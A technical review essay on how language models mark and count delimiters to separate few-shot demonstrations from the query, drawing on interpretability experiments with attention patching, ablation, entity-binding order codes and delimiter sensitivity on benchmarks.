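Causal tests exist for a different model. In *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B synthetic tables with 4 to 20 rows and columns and asked for the cell under a given header in a given row. Their most useful experiment separates the effect of the number of bars from that of distance in tokens. They added either extra bars or the same number of tokens of random characters to the row containing the answer. Accuracy without additions was 72.6%.

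| Added to the row | Accuracy, added before the target column | Accuracy, added after it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bars | 26.2% | 68.8% |
| Random characters | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Extra text hardly affects accuracy, but extra bars before the answer reduce it severely. A model that located columns by distance in tokens should have lost about as much accuracy from either. Extra bars after the answer do no harm, which is also consistent with the model counting bars, because the causal mask prevents later bars from changing any earlier count. The evidence would be stronger if the wrong answers came from the column that a miscount predicts, but Zhang and colleagues report only the accuracy.

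They also tested which attention heads are responsible by swapping rows or columns so that the target cell moved, then patching in the outputs that 20 selected heads had produced at that cell in the original table. A score of 0 means the patch has no effect, and 1 means it fully restores the original preference. Heads chosen because probes could read the index at delimiters scored 0.958 for columns and 0.527 for rows. Heads chosen by the same method at ordinary cells scored 0.025 for columns and 0.006 for rows.

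Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model computes coordinates at the delimiters and then passes them to the cells. Probes support this conclusion because they could read the indices at delimiters in early layers but at cells only after about layer 15. Tables that used commas or HTML tags showed the same delay. The patching scores are a little harder to interpret because swapping two columns also changes the words at each position, so a patch may restore some information about the word along with its column.

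A more serious problem with the probes is that they measure how far across the table a token is, which a model could represent without representing a whole-number count. Because the tables varied in size, Zhang and colleagues divided each index by its maximum in that table, so the middle column of a five-column table and the middle column of an eleven-column table both have the value 0.5.

For rows, the scaling also requires information that the model can't have, because a token in the third row cannot reflect how many rows are still to come. If every number of rows from 4 to 20 is equally likely, the exact row number explains at most about 74% of the variance in the scaled row index. Yet the row probe at cells reached an R² of 0.809, so it probably picked up the size of the table in some other way. Zhang and colleagues split individual tokens at random between the training and test sets,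 so cells of one table could be in both, and the probe could have learned to recognise particular tables.

In a further experiment, the researchers tried to move the model's attention from one column to another. They calculated the average difference between the internal vectors of adjacent column headers, then added multiples of it to a header's vector. Adding it one or more times directed the model towards a column that many steps away, which is good evidence that the column signal affects the answer.

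The evidence is weaker for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that columns are evenly spaced along a line. On the same 0-to-1 scale (which a strong patch can exceed), shifts extracted from real pairs of columns scored 0.197 for one step right, 0.467 for three and 1.079 for four. The team also found that adding a one-step shift to a three-step shift works about as well as a four-step shift. But these shifts are averages of differences, so the sum and the four-step shift should be nearly the same vector whatever shape the representation has.

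### Why rows are harder to interpret than columns

Rows matter more than columns for the delimiter hypothesis, and Qwen3-4B seems to find rows mainly by name. Zhang and colleagues switched off 20 heads that link the row name in the question to the same name in the table, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 5.2%. Switching off the corresponding heads for column names lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points, less than switching off 20 random heads did. The model evidently needs to match the row's name, and can then reach the right column by position.

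This makes sense for a table whose first column identifies each row. Demonstrations in a few-shot prompt have no such identifiers, and the table experiments don't show whether a model would rely more on their order or match them by the content of their input texts.

The two Llama models in the study also behave differently from the Qwen models. Patching the vectors of table tokens had almost no effect in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhang and colleagues think that the final token retrieves the answer directly from the table. They report the tests with extra bars and delimiter heads only for Qwen3-4B. Cho and colleagues' maps come from a Llama model, which may not count separators the way Qwen3-4B does.

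Behavioural results suggest that long counts are unreliable. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested three models on tables of 256 cells, written row by row or column by column. Writing row by row was better by 42 to 54 percentage points for tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, while writing column by column was better by 35 to 59 points for tables with 4 rows and 64 columns.

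When the table was written row by row, models tended to choose a cell in the right row but the wrong column, and when it was written column by column, they tended to do the reverse. They were better at identifying cells grouped together in the text than at aligning cells across delimiters. Ma and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, but this pattern is what one would expect if codes for higher counts lie closer together. A prompt with four demonstrations resembles a short, narrow table, so it should be much easier.

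### Lists and running counts

Lists offer another way to study number, because their items are ordered. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes decoders trained to reconstruct a five-word list from the internal vector of the full stop that closes it. The paper models this vector as a combination of the words and their positions, counted from both ends of the list, and then uses this model to replace a single word by editing the vector.

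This is a word's position within a segment, though. The full stop records which word came third in its own list, which doesn't show how many lists came before the next one. A delimiter that stores this is closer to a summary of the segment it ends than to a segment index.

Models can also keep a running count as they write. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items in a long text by listing them in their reasoning. Transferring the internal states that track the count affected how the listing continued, so the count has a causal role. However, the transferred states also contained information about the items, and the circuit that updates the count is still unknown. The model builds this count while generating its reasoning, whereas a delimiter-based encoding would have to form in early layers as the model reads the prompt.

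*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that models' accuracy in counting list items depended on what the items were, even when the lists were clearly delimited and contained no duplicates or irrelevant items. Controls ruled out tokenization as the explanation. If models answered by reading off an accurate count of separators, the kind of item shouldn't matter, so they are unlikely to count lists by this method alone. Early layers could still contain an accurate delimiter count.

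## How segment signals could separate demonstrations from the query

An accurate delimiter count in the early layers would keep demonstrations apart only if later layers used it. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* proposes a three-step process for few-shot classification, which makes it easier to see where a segment signal would help and where it would interfere.

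### Three steps to a label

In the film review prompt, the process works like this:

1. The colon after each "sentiment" (the forerunner token) gathers information from the review before it, so its vector becomes a summary of that review. In Llama 3 70B the summaries form over roughly the first 28 of the 80 layers.
2. The label copies the summary from the colon. The vector at "positive" then contains both the label and a summary of "a warm and funny film".
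3. The final colon, which holds a summary of the test query's text, attends to labels with similar summaries and copies them. The model predicts the label that contributes most.

Steps 2 and 3 together are a kind of induction circuit, in which a model finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what came after it.

Segmentation matters most in step 1. If the summary at the second demonstration's colon also included words from the first review, it would mix praise with criticism, and step 3 could retrieve the wrong label. Step 2 needs no segment signal, because the label comes directly after its colon. Cho and colleagues found that heads copy information from each token to the next throughout the prompt, not only at labels.

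In step 3, the final colon has to attend to labels in other segments. A segment signal therefore has to limit attention across boundaries only in the heads that build summaries, not in the heads that retrieve labels.

The summaries contain the information the task requires. Cho and colleagues stopped Llama 3 70B at layer 34 and applied their centroid classifier, which labelled 84.27% of test texts correctly, compared with 66.19% for the full model's own predictions. The comparison favours the classifier a little, because it learned from 256 labelled examples while the model had only four demonstrations.

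### Kernel alignment

To judge how good a summary is, Cho and colleagues use kernel alignment, which measures how far two models agree on which texts are similar. For each of 512 texts, they take the vector at the forerunner token and find the 64 other texts whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. They do the same with embeddings from BGE M3, an encoder model that represents whole texts. If A_i and B_i are the two lists of neighbours for text i, the alignment is

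$$\mathrm{KA}_i = \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{64}$$

averaged over all the texts. Two random lists would share about 8 of their 64 entries, so the baseline is 0.125. Lists that share 32 entries would score 0.5.

Forerunner tokens have the best summaries by this measure. Label tokens score well above the baseline even at layer 0, before any information has moved between tokens, but this is an artefact because all texts labelled "positive" start with the same vector at the label, and BGE M3 also tends to put those texts close together. To follow step 2, Cho and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with letters such as "A" and "B". Alignment at the label then jumped just after the summaries at the forerunner tokens stopped improving, as expected if the label copies them.

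Kernel alignment also rises with the number of demonstrations, which Cho and colleagues took as a sign of correct segmentation. But it detects blending only if different test texts follow different demonstrations. If every text followed the same four reviews, blending would add roughly the same vector to every summary and leave most of the neighbours unchanged. Cho and colleagues assigned each test text one fixed sequence of demonstrations, so the result is informative to the extent that these sequences differed between texts.

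There is also some evidence that demonstrations improve the summaries by clarifying the task. Without demonstrations, the texts that Llama 3 70B predicted poorly also had poor summaries, but this relationship disappeared with eight demonstrations. Demonstrations seem to help most with unusual texts, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from moderate blending.

The layer 21 map mentioned earlier is more direct evidence, and it comes from a depth where the summaries are already good. Most heads at the final colon attend mainly to the test query's text and little to the earlier reviews, as step 1 requires. However, the test query's text is also the review nearest the final colon, so heads that simply attended to nearby tokens would produce much the same map.

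### How a segment index could steer attention

A segment index can steer attention by adding a term to the query-key product that is largest when both tokens have the same index. Suppose the attending token is in segment n and an earlier token is in segment m. The product n × m won't do, because it keeps growing as m increases past n. But if the query vector contains the pair (n, 1) and the key vector contains (2m, −m²), with an overall strength β, they contribute

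$$\beta\,(2nm - m^2) = \beta n^2 - \beta\,(n-m)^2$$

The βn² term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The effect is a penalty of β(n − m)², which is zero within a segment and grows with the number of segments between the tokens.

The final colon of the short film review prompt is in segment 2. If β = 3 and all the review words would otherwise get equal scores, a word in segment 1 gets about a twentieth of the weight of a word in the test query, and words in segment 0 get almost nothing. Of the colon's attention to review text, 96% goes to the test query's five words, compared with 36% without the penalty. In the longer version of the prompt, the penalty raises their share from 20% to 87%.

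This method requires an earlier feed-forward network to compute m², but step 1 can use a simpler method. The causal mask prevents a token from attending to any segment with a higher index than its own, so a head that adds βm to every key's score favours the current segment. Exact matching is necessary only when a token must attend to one particular earlier segment.

Counting colons as well as newlines also causes less trouble in step 1 than one might expect. In the short prompt, one delimiter precedes the first review, four precede the second, and seven precede both the test query's text and the final colon. If the colon doesn't count itself, a review and its forerunner token have equal counts, and the gap to the nearest other review is three instead of one. These figures are for evenly spaced codes. If high counts are crowded together, as described earlier, β would have to be larger for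 later segments.

### Two rival mechanisms

A model could also pick out the right review without counting anything if its attention heads gave more weight to nearby tokens, which RoPE makes fairly easy. If each token of distance lowers the attention score by 0.25, the test query's words get 94% of the attention on review text in the short prompt and 92% in the long one. This works about as well as the segment penalty.

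Weighting tokens by nearness works badly when the test query is long. In a 15-token review, the first word would get only 3% of the weight of the last one, and less than six times the weight of the last word of the previous review. Several layers together could reduce this problem, since information from the opening words can reach the end through the words in the middle.

Alternatively, each token might track only the latest delimiter, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it measures the length of a line from the previous newline. The final colon could then attend to everything since the last newline, without the model having to count segments.

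These accounts make different predictions about the attention of the final colon:

| Change | Segment count | Nearby tokens | Latest delimiter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the test query's text much longer | Its first and last words get similar weights | Its first words lose weight | Its first and last words get similar weights |
| Put a newline in the middle of that text | The first half loses weight | Little change | The first half loses weight |
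| Patch the test query's segment code into the second review's words | The second review gains weight | No change | No change |

The layer 21 map isn't enough to choose between them because it covers only one prompt. Cho and colleagues have a separate, more useful result on similarity by position. They put the same test text after different numbers of demonstrations and compared the vectors at its forerunner token in layer 24. The vectors were more alike when the numbers of demonstrations were closer. Vectors for two different texts showed the same pattern but were less similar overall.

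If tokens tracked only the latest delimiter, the number of earlier demonstrations should make little difference, so this result is evidence against that explanation. It doesn't distinguish a segment count from token position, because every demonstration adds both a segment and about 20 tokens. The vectors may also drift because each additional demonstration makes the task clearer. Using demonstrations of very different lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

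### Why late demonstrations may have more influence

Greater similarity between nearby segments could bias step 3. At the final colon, the model looks for labels with similar summaries, but the vectors it compares also reflect position, so late demonstrations have an advantage unrelated to their content. Cho and colleagues use this to explain why demonstrations close to the test query often influence the prediction more.

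For example, suppose four demonstrations match the test query equally well in content, and the attention score falls by 0.3 with each demonstration further back in the prompt. The labels then get 37%, 27%, 20% and 15% of the attention, from latest to earliest. If the two latest labels are "positive" and the two earliest are "negative", nearly two-thirds of the attention goes to "positive".

This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by subtracting the positional part of the vectors and checking whether the bias disappears. Even if it did, the positional part might come from token distance, so the bias is not evidence for delimiter counting in particular.

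### Cutting attention connections

Cho and colleagues tested the three steps in Llama 3 8B by setting selected attention weights to zero, starting from the bottom layer. As controls, they cut equal numbers of randomly chosen connections in the same layers. Accuracy with four demonstrations and no cuts was 68.55%. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Connection cut | Lowest quarter of layers | All layers | Random control, all layers |
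|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration texts to their forerunner tokens | −4.98 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Test query's text to the final colon | −13.87 | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Forerunner tokens to their labels | −2.24 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Labels to the final colon | −5.14 | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Every step matters by this test. When the final colon can't attend to the test query's text, accuracy is little better than random guessing (40.17% against 32.50%). The controls are rather weak, though, because they scatter random cuts over many tokens, while this cut removes most of the information one very important token needs. A fairer comparison would cut the final colon's attention to an equal number of other tokens.

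Information from the demonstrations also reaches the prediction by other routes. Cutting the labels off from the final colon lowers the score by 10.22 points, while removing the demonstrations lowers it by 17.90. In Falcon 7B, the same changes lower the score by 5.92 and 4.28 points, so demonstrations add little there.

Prompts whose demonstrations never contain the query's correct label provide a check on step 3. Llama 3 8B scored only 33.43% on these prompts, and cutting the final colon off from the labels raised its accuracy by 22.95 points. This makes sense if the model copies labels from the prompt, because every label it could copy here is wrong.

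None of these experiments removed attention to delimiters in general. Every token could still attend to the newlines and to the colons after "sentence". Some cuts involved the colons before labels, including one that disconnected all the forerunner tokens from each other and lowered the score by just 1.56 points. But that cut left the other delimiters visible and didn't affect ordinary words. The loss of 28.38 points shows that the final colon needs the test query's text, but not how the model finds where that text begins.

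Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, came closer to a suitable cut by letting the test query attend to only some kinds of token in the demonstrations, always including the labels. Llama 2 7B averaged 36.0% accuracy on six datasets without demonstrations and 70.7% with all demonstration tokens visible. Showing only the template tokens and labels raised accuracy by 31.3 points over the zero-shot figure, compared with 23.4 for stopwords and punctuation within the texts and 1.9 for content words.

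The model evidently gets much of what it needs from the template tokens. These include words such as "Article" and "Answer" as well as colons and newlines, and by step 1 the colon before each label holds a summary of the text. Hiding the template tokens removes both the summaries and any delimiter count, so Bai and colleagues' result can't show which of the two the model relies on.

### Information that crosses between demonstrations

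Complete separation of demonstrations from the query would be a poor description of how models read few-shot prompts. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 on five simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or capitalising a word. They put a tab between each input and its output, and a newline after each pair.

They cut a connection by replacing the keys and values it carries with those from a prompt of random words. In one version, each output could read only its own input, and the final separator could read only the outputs and the test query. This is close to the three-step process with perfectly isolated demonstrations. In another version, they let each input and output also read the corresponding part of the previous demonstration. These are the accuracies of Gemma 2 2B with ten demonstrations:

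| Task | Full model | Isolated demonstrations | Links between neighbours restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 94% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

Isolating the demonstrations barely reduces accuracy on copying and past tenses but greatly reduces it on capital cities and capitalisation. Larger models are also affected. The accuracy of Gemma 2 27B on capitalisation fell from 100% to 34%.

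Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information carried by the links between segments with information from other prompts. In the capitals task, accuracy held up when the replacements were still countries and capitals, and fell when they were arbitrary words. The model therefore needs these links to carry the kind of input and output, and sometimes the task, but not the particular country. It can share the fact that the inputs are countries across segments without mixing up its examples, so France stays paired with Paris. Most of this sharing happens in the lower half of the layers, before the final separator collects the results.

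The links matter even more when examples are ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same present and past tense, so they fit both the past-tense task and plain copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model was still 95% accurate, but isolating the demonstrations reduced this to 56%. Further patching showed that the unambiguous demonstrations drive the correct answers, and that they can override the ambiguous ones only if they have received information about them. So step 1 can't be purely local, at least in these prompts.

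Bakalova and colleagues also cut all the connections through separators other than the last one. With ten demonstrations, Gemma 2 2B lost at most 8 points on any of the five standard tasks, and Gemma 2 9B at most 3. These results don't rule out the delimiter hypothesis, because the random-word prompts contain the same separators and the same number of tokens as the originals, so the cut would have preserved any delimiter count. The experiment shows that separators carry little essential information about individual examples, but not whether separators help the model number those examples.

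Their results do conflict with step 3. When they swapped the queries or keys used to attend to outputs for those from other prompts with the same task, accuracy hardly changed, so the heads were not favouring demonstrations similar to the test query. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Any country-capital pair illustrates the task about equally well, whereas in sentiment classification a review similar to the query is more likely to have the right label. Even there, Cho and colleagues found that more than half of the heads with strong attention to labels did not favour the correct ones. The swap could also have preserved a preference for late demonstrations, because the new vectors came from prompts with the same layout.

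### Order signals that bind entities to attributes

Research on entity binding provides better evidence that models can use something like a segment index. Suppose a text says that Box Z holds some coffee, Box M a stone and Box H a map. A model has to match each object with its box, much as it has to match each review with its label. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that the model gives the entity and the attribute in the k-th pair the same abstract tag. When the experimenters swapped the internal vectors of two attributes, the model still matched each attribute with its original entity, so it was relying on something in the vectors rather than their place in the text.

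Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in Llama 2 7B's middle layers along which the vectors for boxes are arranged in the order the boxes appear. Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and moving it further produced "map". Adding filler words at the start of the text shifted every later token but had almost no effect on the order signal.

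A control by Dai and colleagues suggests that this signal is not a delimiter count. They repeated a clause such as "the PC is in Box Z" so that the second and third distinct boxes appeared at the same token position in different prompts. Both boxes then had the same number of clauses before them, and presumably the same number of commas. A direction still separated them by order, as if the model were counting new boxes. The evidence is not conclusive, because the prompts also differed in how often the clause was repeated, and the direction was newly fitted to these prompts.

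The clearest example of matching codes comes from Llama 3 70B Instruct, a close relative of the model in the layer 2 maps. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. They propose that the model stores an order code with each drink and copies the relevant code to the final token. The copy forms part of that token's query vector, which matches the key of the drink with the same code.

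The test used two stories. In the original, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In the other story, the correct answer was the first drink, tea. Patching the final token's vector from the tea story into the original at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", so the vector must have contained "first drink" but not yet the drink's name. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea".

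This is essentially the query-key matching worked out above, with causal evidence. But it only partly models few-shot prompts, because the code had just two values. It also acts in later layers than those that build summaries in Llama 3 70B, so it resembles retrieval in step 3 more than segmentation in step 1.

Order codes become less reliable as the number of items grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". In a list of 20, patching the order signal largely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The models compensated by also using the words themselves, such as the name in the question.

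A count from the start of the prompt would explain why the signal blurs after the first few groups, but not why it sharpens again near the end. This may be partly an edge effect, because the last group has a neighbour on only one side, and a preference for recent text could also contribute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of a 20-group list, and the results changed little. The number of groups therefore matters more than the number of tokens, and a prompt with four demonstrations has few enough groups for an order code to work fairly well.

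Models can also represent order and role together. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the vectors for the places form a grid, with the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations along another. The grid is clearest in layers 10 to 20. Disturbing it made answers much less accurate, while disturbing random directions had little effect. In a few-shot prompt, a similar grid could represent which demonstration a token belongs to along one direction and whether the token is part of the text or the label along another.

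The origin of these order signals is still unclear. Dai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not found the mechanism behind the one they reported. A model could number entities by counting new names, clauses or delimiters. The patching experiments change the signal after it has formed, so they don't show how it forms. Researchers could test whether it depends on delimiters by blocking early attention to commas and full stops and checking whether the signal survives.

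## What changes when delimiters are removed, replaced or added

Editing a prompt's delimiters is the easiest way to test whether a model relies on them. These edits can change accuracy by tens of percentage points, but most also change something else, such as the task's wording, the distance between tokens or the token at which the model predicts the label. They are therefore better evidence that delimiters matter than of how a model uses them.

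### Seven edits to a film review template

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* reports seven edits to the SST-2 template (`sentence: [text] sentiment: [label] \n`), presumably with the default Llama 3 70B. Every score matches a whole number of the 512 test texts:

| Edit | Accuracy | Correct texts out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.60% | 469 |
| Remove the newlines | 93.36% | 478 |
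| Remove the colons | 85.74% | 439 |
| Remove the field names "sentence: " and "sentiment: " | 79.10% | 405 |
| Remove all of these | 50.98% | 261 |
| Replace the colons with "@" | 91.41% | 468 |
| Replace the colons with "hello" | 78.91% | 404 |
| Replace the colons with "positive" | 71.48% | 366 |

The model works without the newlines when the rest of the template is in place. A score near 92% on 512 texts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gain of nine texts could easily be chance. The result is compatible with the delimiter hypothesis, because each demonstration still has two colons to count. But it is a problem for the two-delimiter method described earlier, which identifies the segment from the balance between newlines and colons. With only colons left, that balance is the same everywhere, so the model would have to count colons against a bias token or find the boundaries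 in another way. The word "sentence" also starts every demonstration, so it could mark the boundary by itself.

Without the colons, the model labels 30 fewer texts correctly. Removing them also moves the forerunner token to the word "sentiment", where the model now has to summarise the review and predict the label. The drop could come from a poorer summary, even if the model separates the demonstrations as well as before.

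The "@" result is the best evidence that the colon itself isn't special. Replacing the colons with "@" changes only the character, not the number or position of the marks, and the model got just one more text wrong. Cho and colleagues conclude that any token can serve as a delimiter if it recurs at suitable places, though they recommend tokens without meaning. The "hello" result fits this conclusion poorly, because "hello" recurs as regularly as "@", yet the model did worse with it than with no colons at all. Perhaps the early heads don't treat "hello" as a delimiter, or perhaps a greeting in the middle of each demonstration makes the task less clear.

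Using "positive" as a delimiter creates a separate problem because it is also one of the labels. A negative demonstration would read "sentence positive the plot goes nowhere sentiment positive negative". In another experiment, on Llama 3 8B, Cho and colleagues tried forerunner tokens whose initial vectors already favoured one label. The final predictions favoured the same label, and this bias disappeared when they corrected for the preference the model showed when given no test text. This kind of bias may explain most of the drop to 71.48%.

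With everything removed, the prompt reads "a warm and funny film positive the plot goes nowhere negative I would watch it again", and the model does no better than guessing. Cho and colleagues suggest that the missing delimiters disrupt the summaries of both the demonstrations and the test query. However, the edit also removes the forerunner token and the only words indicating that the task is to judge sentiment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation.

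The same table may contain a better comparison. The field names are printed with their colons. If Cho and colleagues removed exactly those strings, the prompt without field names had already lost its forerunner token and task words, and the model still got 79.10% right. The last removal would then have taken away only the newlines, lowering accuracy by 28 points, although removing newlines has no effect when the field names are present. Newlines and field names would therefore be substitutes, and the model would fail only when it has neither. Even so, a newline also shows that the word before it ended a line, which helps to identify "positive" as a label and not as part of the review.

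### Hiding the template from the test query

Bai and colleagues separated the effects of different tokens more systematically. In their main experiment, they not only showed the test query a single type of token (template, stopword or content), as described in the previous section, but also hid one type and left the other two visible. The vectors in the demonstrations stay the same, so the colons and newlines keep whatever information they have gathered. The table shows average accuracy over six classification datasets with four demonstrations, and the change in percentage points when Bai and colleagues hid one type:

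| Model | Nothing hidden | Content | Stopwords | Template | Template, with newlines visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | −2.0 | −9.1 | −37.6 | −12.8 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 | −9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 | −7.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 | −3.8 |

The last column is the most relevant to delimiters. Newlines count as both template tokens and stopwords, so the main experiment hid them whenever it hid either type. Bai and colleagues then repeated it without hiding the newlines, and most of the damage disappeared. (A caption describes the newlines as hidden in this version too, but the text and the much smaller losses indicate that they were visible.)

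The newlines therefore matter a great deal here, whereas Llama 3 70B did not need them on SST-2. A likely reason is that the field names still mark each boundary when the newlines are deleted from the SST-2 template, but hiding the whole template leaves the test query with almost nothing to mark a boundary.

The role of the newlines is less clear. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on AGNews, which has four labels, was 0.9% with the template and newlines hidden and 69.8% with the newlines visible. Random guessing among the labels would score about 25%, so a model at 0.9% is mostly failing to answer with any of them. Much of the improvement could come from the model learning the answer format, which it can do without telling the demonstrations apart.

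The colons matter less. When the test query could attend to the labels and the template tokens, hiding the colons from it lowered average accuracy by about 7 points in Llama 7B and 3 points in Llama 33B.

Quantity doesn't explain the template's importance, because content tokens are about four times as common. Bai and colleagues checked this by letting the test query attend only to the labels and ten other tokens of a single type. Mistral 7B averaged 76.3% with ten template tokens, 70.8% with ten stopwords and 58.0% with ten content tokens.

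### When accuracy falls with the delimiters intact

Bai and colleagues also deleted tokens from the prompt, which removes any information that would have passed through them. When they deleted only the template from both the demonstrations and the test query, accuracy was 0% for every model and dataset. This resembles the collapse on SST-2, but here newlines still separated the parts of the prompt. Restoring just the last token of the template returned accuracy to its original level. The models had evidently lost their cue to give an answer, which may also explain much of the SST-2 collapse.

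Deleting the template only from the demonstrations was less damaging. Llama 33B kept an average accuracy of 63.0%, though Llama 7B fell to 29.0%. In this version the test query has a different format from the demonstrations, which could itself make the task harder.

The most useful controls keep the delimiters and change the words around them. In one, Bai and colleagues swapped the field names, so that "Answer:" introduced the text and "Article:" introduced the label. In the others, they replaced the field names with random strings such as "dsafjkldafdsajk", either the same strings in every demonstration or different ones each time. The colons and newlines remained. These are the average accuracies:

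| Model | Original | Field names swapped | Same random strings | Different random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 64.2% |

Swapping the field names leaves the number of delimiters unchanged and hardly affects their spacing, but Llama 7B still loses 25 points. A similar loss after a delimiter is removed therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has failed to track the number of delimiters.

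Repetition also helps. Using different random strings each time lowers accuracy further in all four models, most of all in Llama 13B. Models may use any recurring words as landmarks, as they could use "sentence" on SST-2. But repetition also makes it easier to recognise the demonstrations as examples of one task.

### Thirty characters between examples

A more controlled edit is to change only the character that separates one example from the next. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 such characters, including the newline, comma, hash and question mark. Their main benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from philosophy to science. All the models were instruction-tuned versions:

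| Model | Best | Worst | Average | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.99% (newline) | 33.68% (&) | 39.83% | 18.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.02% (!) | 41.53% (#) | 49.73% | 23.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.16% (!) | 30.79% (?) | 43.36% | 29.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.23% (!) | 64.18% (closing bracket) | 73.66% | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59% (@) | 32.97% (?) | 69.30% | 45.63 |

The ranges are in percentage points. In relative terms, Gemma's accuracy roughly halves between its best and worst delimiters. Qwen's range should probably be slightly larger, since the full results include an accuracy of 40.05% with a dollar sign as the delimiter. These differences are big enough that the choice of delimiter can put any of the three smaller models in first place.

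A range depends on only the highest and lowest of the 30 results, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical choice. Without the question mark and the colon, GPT-4o's range would shrink from 45.6 points to 17.6. Su and colleagues used probabilities for the open models, but GPT-4o's interface didn't provide them, so a text-matching rule extracted answers from its written output. Some of GPT-4o's errors could be answers that the rule missed.

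The effect also varies a lot between benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the ranges for the four open models were 1.8 to 10.5 points. On CommonsenseQA they were 5.1 to 40.0 points. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest range there, so size evidently doesn't solve the problem. The difference between benchmarks suggests that the models don't have a general inability to separate examples, since that would presumably affect every benchmark.

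All 30 versions have the same number of separators in the same places, so the choice of mark should make little difference if heads count any mark that recurs regularly. The delimiter hypothesis could still hold if heads treat only some marks as delimiters, such as those that often ended a unit of text in training. The newline and the exclamation mark fit this description and were the best choices for the open models. Newlines also made up 67% of the delimiters that Su and colleagues counted in an open instruction-tuning dataset.

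Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o did best with "@" and scored slightly below its average with the newline. The marks also have their own meanings. A question mark after an answer, as in "B?", suggests doubt, and it was the worst choice for two of the five models. MMLU questions normally put each answer option on its own line, so a model that counts newlines could still do so when another character separates the examples.

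Tokenization may also contribute. GPT-4o's tokenizer can join a punctuation mark to the word that follows it, so a hash directly before the next question could end up in the same token as the question's first word, while a newline would stay separate.

Su and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to few-shot sentiment classification. They used two datasets with many classes, replaced the labels with neutral names such as "class_00", and compared a newline with a space between demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking77, one of the datasets, ranged from 20% to 80% depending on this choice. The sensitivity persisted as the number of demonstrations rose from two to ten. Neutral labels may make the boundary between demonstrations more important because "class_00", unlike "positive", gives no hint of which text it belongs to.

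### Dictionary lookup and possible remedies

To find out why the separator matters, Su and colleagues used a lookup task in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. Newlines raised the score of the correct key by 25% compared with spaces, a statistically significant increase.

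They computed this score by feature ablation, which changes part of the input and measures the effect on the output. The 25% therefore means that the answer depends more on the correct key when newlines separate the entries. They describe this as a rise in attention, but the score isn't an attention weight. We would expect the same result whenever a model gets better at looking up keys, whatever the reason. The result is compatible with better segmentation, but it doesn't identify the heads involved or show that they count.

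Naming the delimiter in the prompt was the more successful of the two remedies tested. Adding a sentence such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by #" raised average MMLU accuracy from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, and by about 3 points for the two Llama models. On CommonsenseQA, the Llama models gained 26 to 28 points.

Naming the delimiter helps on average but doesn't make the Llama models much less sensitive to the choice. On the full MMLU, the range across delimiters only falls from 18.3 to 17.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and it rises slightly for the 70B model, from 16.1 to 16.5. Qwen's range does shrink, to 15.7. The large gains on CommonsenseQA may have little to do with delimiters. The new sentence replaced an existing task description for MMLU but seems to have been an addition for CommonsenseQA, so the models may have benefited from learning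 that the questions were multiple-choice.

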